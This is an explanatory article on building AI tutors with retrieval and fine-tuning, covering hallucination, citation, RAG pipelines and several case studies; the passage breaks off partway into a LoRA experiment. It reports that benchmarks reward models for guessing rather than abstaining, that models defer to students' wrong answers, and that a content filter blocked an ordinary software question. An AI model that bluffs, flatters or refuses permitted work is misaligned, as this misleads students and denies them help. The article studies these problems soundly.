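# Retrieval and Fine-Tuning in AI Tutors: Sources, Citations and the Reliability of Answers

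## Where an AI tutor's answers come from

An AI tutor answers students' questions or guides their work in a subject using a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The simplest kind is a general chatbot instructed to behave like a teacher, and everything it tells students about a subject comes from what the model learned when a company trained it. A school or university can add to that in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as lecture notes and worked solutions, which changes the model itself. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. When a student asks a question, the system searches a chosen collection of documents (the corpus) for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt (the text the model receives) along with the question.

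An AI tutor's answer can draw on the model's original training, on fine-tuning or on text in the prompt. Most disputes about how to build a reliable tutor concern how much to rely on each.

### How facts get into the weights

The first stage of training, pretraining, starts with a very large body of text. Developers cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. A second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, partly by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the full training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute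 for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

A model learns facts through many small adjustments to its weights, rather than by someone entering them one by one. Linking France with Paris, for example, helps it predict the word after "The capital of France is". Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process by training small models (44 million parameters) on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During the stall, the models were developing a recall mechanism in which early layers gather the parts of a name, later layers look up what goes with it, and a final step selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. They learned which birthplace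 belonged to which person only after the stall.

The lookup itself has a compact form, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) set out as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each row of K is a "key" that matches some pattern in x. When a key matches, the layer adds the corresponding row of V, the "value", to its output. The function f applies a simple non-linear filter to the strength of the match. Zucchet and colleagues compare training to lossy compression, which keeps some of the information in the training text and discards the rest.

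A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Models now have a great deal of it on well-documented subjects. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with the relation reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer at once. Thinking, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly. Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly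 found that using reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers made recall more reliable without adding any new facts.

An AI tutor can therefore give a wrong answer even when the model has learned the fact. This is more reassuring for some courses than for others. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text, and it covers much of an introductory biology syllabus. It does not include a lecturer's own notation or the marking scheme for next week's assignment.

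### Why a model cannot name its source

Provenance is the record of where a statement in an answer came from. Pretraining normally keeps no such record, because the text has no labels tying facts to their origins and each document slightly changes a vast number of weights that other documents also change. If a student asks for the source, the model predicts what a source would look like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, and two also gave the wrong university.

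This is a consequence of how developers train models, and they could train them differently. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into every document of a synthetic collection, continued a model's training on it, and then taught the model to give the identifier with its answer. The model did this reasonably well even for documents that the citation training had not covered. However, the documents were short lists of facts about fictitious people, which are very different from the text on the open web.

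Other researchers try to trace an answer back to its training data. Liu and colleagues built a system that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the full training data in a few seconds, but they warn against reading the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) supports that warning. It compared two ways of searching the training text of a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while a method based on the model's gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the weights) was better at finding the passages that most affected the prediction. Many of those influential passages did not contain the fact, but strengthened the model's predictions about common names or about the kind of answer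 that such a sentence takes. The passages that stated the fact and those that affected the prediction overlapped more in larger models, so the gap may be smaller in today's systems.

AI tutors still have no usable way to trace an answer to the training data that caused it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 tracing methods on seven fine-tuned models and found low agreement between methods that rely on different kinds of evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed mainly for transparency. Even there, tracing relies on similarity because the causal calculation is intractable at that scale.

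### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at OpenAI, make the fullest argument that models would hallucinate even if the training text had no errors.

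Their argument begins with a simpler task than writing, that of judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort it: anything above a certain probability counts as valid. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, by the inequality

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is its error rate in the sorting task ("is it valid?"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is tiny for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it sort good spelling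 from bad, whereas birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's finding that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly, and models seldom get them wrong. The rule gives a minimum because hallucinations also have other causes. Models have been notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these usually occur in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the network being a poor substitute for a database. The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured also add to the errors.

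Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it doesn't know enough. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. The group examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

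The group also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while right answers minus wrong ones rose from 5% to 28% of the questions, which implies that wrong answers dropped from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The proposed fix is to print the scoring rule with the question. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts three, guessing improves the expected score only above 75% confidence, and a model can adjust to that. The experiment shows that the usual scores favor guessing, but it is harder to know from outside the companies how strongly those scores have shaped actual products.

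*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats other explanations of hallucination as complementary. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues replied in a 2025 preprint that a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the proof does not rule out a cautious tutor. Another explanation is that post-training on human ratings contributes to the problem, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. This matters in a classroom, and *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to give correct guidance when the student had already proposed a wrong answer.

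### One question, three tutors

Suppose a student in a geometry course asks, "Is a parallelogram a trapezoid?" The course textbook defines a trapezoid as a four-sided figure with exactly one pair of parallel sides, so the expected answer is no. Many other books define it as having at least one pair, which makes the answer yes.

A tutor that relies on its original training has very likely met both definitions and may give either one. At its best, it will explain both and ask which one the course uses, since the weights do not connect this student with a particular textbook, even if that book was among the billions of training documents. If the student asks for a page number, any number the tutor gives is a guess.

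Fine-tuning on the textbook and its exercises shifts the model's weights towards "exactly one pair", so the tutor will probably answer no without being told which course it serves. It still can't cite a page, and if the next edition switches definitions, the tutor will go on teaching the old one until someone retrains it. It may also fail to apply a definition learned this way to questions that weren't in the exercises. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same new facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. After fine-tuning on sentences about fictional celebrities that ran from name to description, the model scored near zero at picking the right name from a description, but it was almost perfect with the sentences in the prompt. The prompt had a moderate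 advantage on a richer set of made-up categories. When the researchers first had a model write out rephrasings and inferences and added these to the training examples, fine-tuning matched the prompt and in many cases did better. These results come from an older generation of models, but they explain why training a tutor on a textbook doesn't guarantee that it can apply what the textbook teaches to new questions.

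The retrieval tutor receives the textbook's definition along with the question. The text in the prompt shapes the answer during a single pass through the network and leaves the weights unchanged, a process that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) called in-context learning. This tutor can quote the definition and link to the page, and a new edition requires only a new file. But it cannot use a passage that the search failed to find. If the search returns the section on the area of a trapezoid instead, the model falls back on its parametric knowledge and may well answer yes. Even when the search returns the right passage, nothing ensures that the model relies on it, as Khalifa and colleagues point out.

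All three tutors have the same original training. The retrieval tutor needs this training to understand the definition and to work out that a figure with two pairs of parallel sides does not meet it.

### Correctness, groundedness and learning

The trapezoid example also shows why an assessment of reliability should treat correctness and groundedness separately. An answer is correct if it is true, or right by the standard of the course, so "yes" can be correct in one classroom and wrong in another. An answer is grounded if the passages that the model received support it. In a course where the correct answer is "no", a tutor that has received only the area formula and answers "no" gives a correct answer that isn't grounded. If the corpus still holds an earlier edition with the other definition, the tutor can answer "yes" and cite the page accurately, which makes the answer grounded but still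 wrong for the course.

A high score for correct answers doesn't show that a tutor's students learn, because learning is a change in what the student can do afterwards. A student who asks whether a rhombus is a trapezoid may copy down a correct, well-cited "no" and be unable to answer the same question a week later. A tutor that instead asks how many pairs of parallel sides a rhombus has may teach the student more. Choi and Smith describe a 2025 study at a university in Budapest in which students with unrestricted use of AI often did better on the tasks they used it for but gained substantially less knowledge. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (October 2026) coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching moves and only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. The researchers interpret the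 studies with human learners as showing that such tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches and how much the student engages.

Course teams have four options for what to add to a model's original training. They can use retrieval, which lets them control the sources and gives students something to check. They can fine-tune the model, hoping it will learn the course's content or way of teaching. They can do both and maintain two systems. Or they can do neither, if they think a strong general model already covers most of the syllabus and each added part could fail. The choice depends first on which design gives more correct answers, and then on whether source curation (deciding what enters the corpus, checking it and keeping it current) still helps when the sources contradict the model. It also depends on how much a citation proves, whether learners catch the remaining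 mistakes, and how these tutors perform in real courses.

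## The case for answering from retrieved sources

The first argument for retrieval is that it lets lecturers control a tutor's sources. They can read every document in a course corpus and remove any that shouldn't be there, but they can't inspect the trillions of tokens used to train a general model. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes a tutor for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin that answered from the course's slides, lecture transcripts, announcements and scripts. The paper concludes that a custom tutor is most valuable when it has specialised material that general tools such as ChatGPT lack.

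A corpus is also easy to change. During seven weeks of spring 2025, the Trinity team added new slides and transcripts two to four times a week without training anything. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method under its present name. They built one search index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked the system who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands in between. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the index from the right year, but 12% and 4% with the other index. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) still counts this "direct writability" among retrieval's main advantages.

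Lewis and colleagues described their corpus as human-readable and human-writable. A student who doubts an answer can open the retrieved passage, although the link may lead to a real page that doesn't support the answer. If a lecturer finds a mistake, they can often trace it to a file and correct it there.

Retrieval also gives a tutor a practical rule for abstaining, which is to decline when the search finds nothing relevant. Even small models can follow this rule. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models from 2024 and 2025 five passages that didn't contain the answer and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 1% of the questions. However, when the passages did contain the answer, the instruction reduced the share of questions that the models answered from 92% to 79%, and nearly half of the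 lost answers had been correct. The instruction was also less effective against bad sources. When one of the five passages supported a wrong answer, the models still answered 42% of the time.

Retrieved passages alone can make larger models less cautious about answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in their test when it had no passages, but only 19% when it had some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 84% to 52%. The passages let the models answer more questions correctly, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information. These models have since been superseded, but the result is still a reason to build an explicit rule for abstaining into a tutor and to test it.

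### From a textbook page to a cited answer

A retrieval tutor needs considerable preparation before students can use it. Software extracts the text from books and slides, transcribes recorded lectures, and runs character recognition on scanned pages. If scanning drops a minus sign, it will be missing from every later step. The system then splits the text into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Wright (2027), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, used passages of 1,500 tokens for a course at the University of Virginia. These overlapped by 100 tokens so that a sentence near a cut is likely to appear whole in at least one passage. Short passages are easier to match to a narrow question, but they may separate a rule from its exceptions.

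When a question arrives, many systems search in two ways and combine the results. The first is keyword search, usually with a formula known as BM25:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / (f(t) + k · L)

The sum runs over the words t in the question. f(t) is how many times t occurs in the passage, and IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for words that few passages contain. L is 1 for a passage of average length and larger for a longer one. The constant k, often 1.2, limits how much repetition raises the score, so a second occurrence of a word adds less than the first.

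The second way uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model computes one for each passage in advance and one for each question as it comes in. The system then compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings can match a question to a passage that uses different words, while keyword search is good at matching names and exact terms. Lewis and colleagues found that a system using embedding search answered 44% of a set of everyday factual questions correctly, compared with 32% using BM25, a keyword search method. BM25 did better on a fact-checking task, perhaps because the claims were full of names.

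Suppose the geometry student asks again, "Is a parallelogram a trapezoid?", and the textbook contains these three passages:

- A (definition): "A trapezoid has exactly one pair of parallel sides."
- B (area): "Two copies of a trapezoid form a parallelogram, so the area of the trapezoid is half the area of the parallelogram."
- C (definition): "A parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides."

Suppose the keyword weights are 3 for "trapezoid", 2 for "parallelogram" and 0 for "is" and "a", and that differences in length have no effect (L = 1). With k = 1.2, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the score, and a word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times its weight. Passage A scores 3.0 and C scores 2.0. Passage B, the one on area, scores highest, at 1.375 × (3 + 2) = 6.9, because it uses both words twice.

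Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (4, 3) and passage A is (12, 5), their similarity is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 0.97. With (0, 2) for B and (2, 0) for C, the other similarities are 0.60 and 0.80. To combine the two searches, divide each BM25 score by the highest one and average the result with the cosine similarity. Passage B is still first:

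| Passage | BM25 | Cosine | Combined | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trapezoid defined | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| B: area of a trapezoid | 6.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| C: parallelogram defined | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together to judge whether the passage helps answer the question. It is slower than the first search, so systems run it only on the short list from that search. Its scores here are invented, like the other inputs. A relevance threshold of 0.5 removes passage B, and the tutor's model can work out from A and C that the answer is no. At a threshold of 0.8, C would also drop out, and the model would have to rely on its parametric knowledge of parallelograms, which is safe enough. At 0.95, no passages would remain, and the tutor would abstain even though its textbook answers the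 question.

Finally, the system assembles the prompt. O'Regan and Kokaram's tutor gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, the ten best passages, recent conversation, the current date for questions about deadlines, and an instruction to cite sources down to the slide or page. Parts of the system other than the search and the model can also cause problems. Until the team added a workaround, a content filter blocked the question "How do I install Nuke" because it did not recognise Nuke as the name of the course's visual-effects software.

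### Which component to repair

A wrong answer can come from the search or from the model, and the overall accuracy of a tutor combines the two:

accuracy = P(right passage found) × P(correct given that passage) + P(not found) × P(correct without it)

Two invented tutors show why the parts matter more than the total:

| | Tutor 1 | Tutor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage found | 70% | 95% |
| Correct given that passage | 95% | 78% |
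| Correct without it | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy if the search were perfect | 95% | 78% |
| Accuracy if the model never erred with the right passage | 79% | 96.5% |

For Tutor 1 the calculation is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.755. The two tutors would score the same on a benchmark, but the first needs better search and would gain little from a stronger model, while the second needs a model that interprets passages more accurately. A course team can tell them apart by checking, for a sample of questions, whether the search returned the right passage, and then testing how well the model answers when given the right passage by hand.

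Lewis and colleagues built a similar split into their original system, which computed the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where z runs over the passages that the search returned. The first factor is the weight that the search gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the model writes y after reading it. Their training adjusted the search and the model together. Trinity's tutor did without such joint training, so its developers could replace either part on its own.

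The last term of the accuracy formula, which depends on what the model already knows, has grown. The 2020 system got 11.8% of factual questions right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested got 35–62% right when the passages were insufficient, though some of those correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A current model may do far better on a standard subject. If Tutor 1 answered 90% of questions correctly without the right passage, its accuracy would be 93.5%, and a perfect search would add only 1.5 points. Retrieval can therefore improve accuracy most on subjects the model knows poorly.

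The formula counts an abstention as a failure, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, so a course team should count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Wright's experiment suggests that search may not be the main problem for a strong model. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, answered 59 questions about the machine-learning course from retrieved passages. For the 45 questions on a single topic, the search found the right page 43 times. A second model, GPT-5 mini, rated 11 of the 59 answers as ungrounded, and only two of those were search failures. In the other nine, Claude had relevant passages but added details that they did not support. Wright suspects that a model given isolated excerpts tends to fill in the surrounding context. The search was easy, because the corpus had only 21 passages and five were retrieved for each question. An unsupported detail may also be true,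 and the answers averaged 9.05 out of 10 for quality.

### CourseChat at the University of Lethbridge

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes where a working tutor fails. The tutor, a pilot system called CourseChat, covers six undergraduate business courses at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. It runs on two small campus servers, so the university doesn't have to send textbooks or student conversations to an outside company.

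Each course has its own collection of documents, even when two lecturers teach sections of the same course from different materials. All six share one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The model receives passages only from the course that the student has opened. In a test of five courses, all 400 checks of this separation passed. The separation controls which passages reach the model, but not what the model adds from its training.

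Citations in an answer open "source cards" with an excerpt and, where available, the chapter, section or page. The interface also shows a relevance score, with a note that it measures how well a passage matches the question, not how likely the answer is to be right. Each course has a minimum score, which students can raise but not lower. The search gives original lectures and readings priority over model-generated study aids. If a lecturer has restricted the tutor to one module and the search finds nothing there, the tutor may search the rest of the course and report that it did so. If it still finds nothing suitable, it tells the student that the evidence is missing.

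The developers made one of the largest improvements without changing the model, by rewriting the component that works out what a follow-up question refers to. A student who has just read about net present value may ask, "Can you show me that with numbers?", which is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the topic. In five of the courses, the old version kept the intended topic in 23–40% of follow-ups when tested in isolation. The live system with the new version kept it in 90–100%.

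Even then, the search found no qualifying passage for 93 of the 400 turns. Some of these were deliberate refusals, but 66 were other requests, covering 24 topics. When the developers searched for the bare concept instead of the student's wording, they found evidence on 19 of the 24, so for most topics the failure came from the wording of the query. The other five topics needed work on the content or the index.

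The developers also tested other language models in September 2026. To replace the 8B model, a candidate had to be clearly better at tutoring and no more than 30% slower. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, took 1.75 to 3.36 times as long. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, both from 2024, were fast enough and, like the 8B model, passed all twelve test questions. But the tests checked only for expected keywords and citations, and lecturers had not yet compared the explanations. Two other models returned empty answers because of how the serving software handled them, so the trials did not measure their ability.

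A separate test compared the 8B system with one built on a 35-billion-parameter model, using the same passages in twelve fixed cases. The larger model's answers were better in five cases, worse in three, and equal or mixed in four. It corrected some accounting and pricing mistakes but presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as guaranteed. The prompt and answer format also differed, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Shapiro and Lindemann kept the 8B model because no alternative had yet shown an overall advantage, and they explicitly don't claim that it is the best choice in general.

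They also audited ten answers from the textbook courses. Three were supported by the sources, one was partly grounded, and two contradicted their sources. In the other four cases, the search missed evidence that the corpus contained. Every citation led to a real source, even in the answers that got the source wrong. Since the developers picked the requests to diagnose problems, the audit doesn't give an error rate, but it shows both kinds of failure from the accuracy formula in one system. A current frontier model would probably misread fewer passages, but it could not make up for a passage on local material that the search had missed.

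Shapiro and Lindemann state that their results "do not establish learning gains". They had not run a controlled classroom study, lecturers had not yet rated the answers, and no full class had used the system at once.

### Searching a graph instead of passages

Passage search suits questions that one page can answer, but a question such as "What does the Whaleman's Chapel represent?", about *Moby-Dick*, needs material from across the novel. In graph-based retrieval, a language model reads the whole corpus in advance and records how its people, places and concepts are connected. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for a finance course in *How to Build an AI Tutor That Can Adapt to Any Course*. A model extracted concepts and relations from the lectures, such as "Sub-Prime Crisis" *affects* "Mortgage-Backed Securities", and people checked them. A question about one concept could then also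 retrieve related concepts. The evidence that this improved answers is a few sample questions and a survey of 50 students.

Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, made a larger comparison using EduScopeQA, a dataset of 3,176 questions on texts in literature, history, science and computer science. Of these, 2,734 are about a specific fact, 309 require a chapter or section to answer, and 133 concern the themes of a whole work. They compared OpenAI's embedding-based file search with two modes of GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that groups related concepts into clusters and writes a summary of each. Its Local mode gathers the concepts nearest to the question, and its Global mode combines summaries from the whole corpus. GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, wrote all the answers.

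The judge was also a language model, the still smaller GPT-4.1 nano, which compared the answers in pairs. A system's win rate is its wins plus half its ties, divided by the number of comparisons, so 0.50 is par. Averaged over the four subjects, the win rates for agreement with the reference answer were:

| Question type | OpenAI file search | GraphRAG Local | GraphRAG Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific fact | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
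| Chapter or section | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Theme of the whole work | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

File search was best for facts, and Global mode was best for everything broader. The differences between subjects are harder to interpret because the article's discussion lists some very low file search scores under literature, while its table lists them under science. In another test on altered textbooks, Local mode did best with the longest books.

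The judge's preferences should be treated with some caution. Jain and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) found that such judges also favour longer answers. On specific questions, Global mode had a win rate of 0.84 for how well an answer would help a student learn, even though it lost on agreement with the reference answer. A bias towards longer answers could produce that pattern. The evaluation also involved no students.

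Other comparisons support the advantage more for broad questions than for factual ones. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) repeated its evaluation with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 as judges, and Global mode still covered a wider range of themes when results were averaged over both answer orders. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) found that plain embedding search beat most graph systems on factual correctness in several datasets, though the result reversed in two others. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine designs on medical questions and found that answers did not improve in proportion to the amount of material retrieved.

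Graphs also require more time and computing. Jain and colleagues put GraphRAG's use of resources at 10 to 20 times that of file search, but their measurements vary more widely. Preparing an average set of texts took 36 minutes and about 4,000 calls to a language model, against 11 seconds for file search. A school has to do this only once per edition, but each question then takes about 5 seconds with file search, 37 in GraphRAG's Local mode and 70 in its Global mode. Newer models may have shortened these times. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) still concludes that simpler search may be more practical on a tight budget, even though it produced lower-quality answers in that study.

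One compromise is to send each question to the method that suits it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano make this choice, and the combined system beat each method alone on agreement with the reference answers, with win rates of 60–80%. It still took 45 seconds per question on average.

A model can also rewrite the course material in advance as a small wiki, with links between concepts and citations to the lectures. In Wright's experiment, 14 questions required material from more than one page. The judge found 64% of their answers grounded with passage search and 100% with the wiki. But with the wiki, the model received the same pages for every question, and those pages covered everything the questions asked about. Because there was no search step that could fail, the gap indicates how much a course might gain from selecting material better, and is only weak evidence for wikis over passages.

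## The case for fine-tuning the tutor

A tutor can find the right page of the textbook and still give an answer that confuses the class. Students of control engineering, for example, have to define their variables, derive each result in a set order and explain what it means physically. A tutor that skips steps or changes notation halfway is of little use to them, even if its algebra is right. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* that retrieved course material does not guarantee this kind of consistency. A few hundred worked answers show how the lecturer uses the textbook's definitions and formulas, and fine-tuning on those answers can make the model write that way by default.

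The obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to describe the desired tutoring style in the prompt. Polygence, a company that offers one-on-one tutoring for research projects, tried this with GPT-4 in 2024. Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) report in *TeachLM* that every new situation needed another rule, and that the prompts could not reliably make even simple changes, such as shortening replies. Newer models and retrieved examples of good tutoring did not solve the problem. They blame post-training that rewards complete answers in as few turns as possible, while a good tutor often holds the answer back until the student has tried. However, Perczel and Chow run Polygence, which went on to build a fine-tuned tutor, and current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did.

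A fine-tuned tutor has no search step that can fail or slow it down, and its prompts are shorter. Wright's tutor, which retrieves five passages of up to 1,500 tokens each, could add 7,500 tokens to every question. Fine-tuning may also make a small model good enough for a narrow task, and a university can run a small model on its own computers.

### Imitation, preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a question x with an answer y that the lecturer would accept, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

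L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the lecturer's answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on far less text. Every token has equal weight, whether it is a comma or a minus sign in a derivation.

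Preference training adds examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected such pairs while teaching assistants graded a university probability course. For each student's solution, an assistant saw two suggested comments and could use one, edit it or write a new one. An edited or new comment counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on about 1,400 examples and used the resulting model for the next assignment.

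For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO reduces

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves away from the copy. If training starts from the copy, the bracket is initially 0 and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred comment is twice as likely as at the start and the rejected one is half as likely, the bracket is 1.39 and, with β = 0.1, the loss is 0.63.

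In a blind test, ten current and former staff of the course preferred the DPO model's comments to those of GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model, by 57% to 40%. They rated the DPO comments 3.13 out of 5 for insight, against 2.79 for GPT-4o. A version trained only to imitate past comments scored 2.82, so training on preferences probably improved the comments in a way that imitation had not. The small model had help from GPT-4o, which first identified what was right or wrong in each solution.

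In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training. People first rate sample responses, and their ratings are used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the tutor's weights to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) reports that this was significantly more effective than SFT at getting a model to follow teaching instructions, because the ratings captured subtle differences over long conversations.

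Reinforcement learning is a poor way to add information, because the model can't be rewarded for a fact it never writes. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted two-digit secrets in training examples. SFT stored 92% of the information in the secrets, and a common reinforcement learning method stored none. SFT on real student conversations therefore risks storing private details in the model's weights.

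### LoRA: a small correction to a large matrix

Updating every weight in a model with billions of parameters takes more memory than many departments have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x, a list of 4,096 numbers, by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16,777,216 entries of W. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer's output h becomes

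h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

The rank r sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a fixed scale. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the input to 8 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those 8 numbers into a correction to the full output. The number of trainable values is

8 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 8 = 65,536

or 1/256 of the original matrix. In general, LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in × d_out. In exchange, every correction to this layer has to be a mixture of the same eight patterns, the columns of B.

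The trained matrices form an adapter, which can be stored separately from the model. Adapter files are typically tens to hundreds of megabytes, so a university could keep one base model and load a different adapter for each course. Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, which would be 16 to 28 kilobytes for the matrix above. An adapter usually corrects many matrices, so its total capacity is larger. Capacity also depends on where the adapter is placed in the network. On a small Qwen2.5 model, adapters on the feed-forward layers, which work like a key-value memory, stored more than four times as much as adapters of similar size on the attention layers, which carry information between words.

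### The control-systems experiment

Lu and colleagues used LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 to fine-tune two 2024 models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, for a third-year course in linear control systems. They collected 360 exercises and rewrote the solutions in one format, with a "Method" section for the derivation and a "Teaching Points" section for key concepts and common errors. They used 270 exercises for training, 36 to choose the best version of each model, and 54 for the final test.

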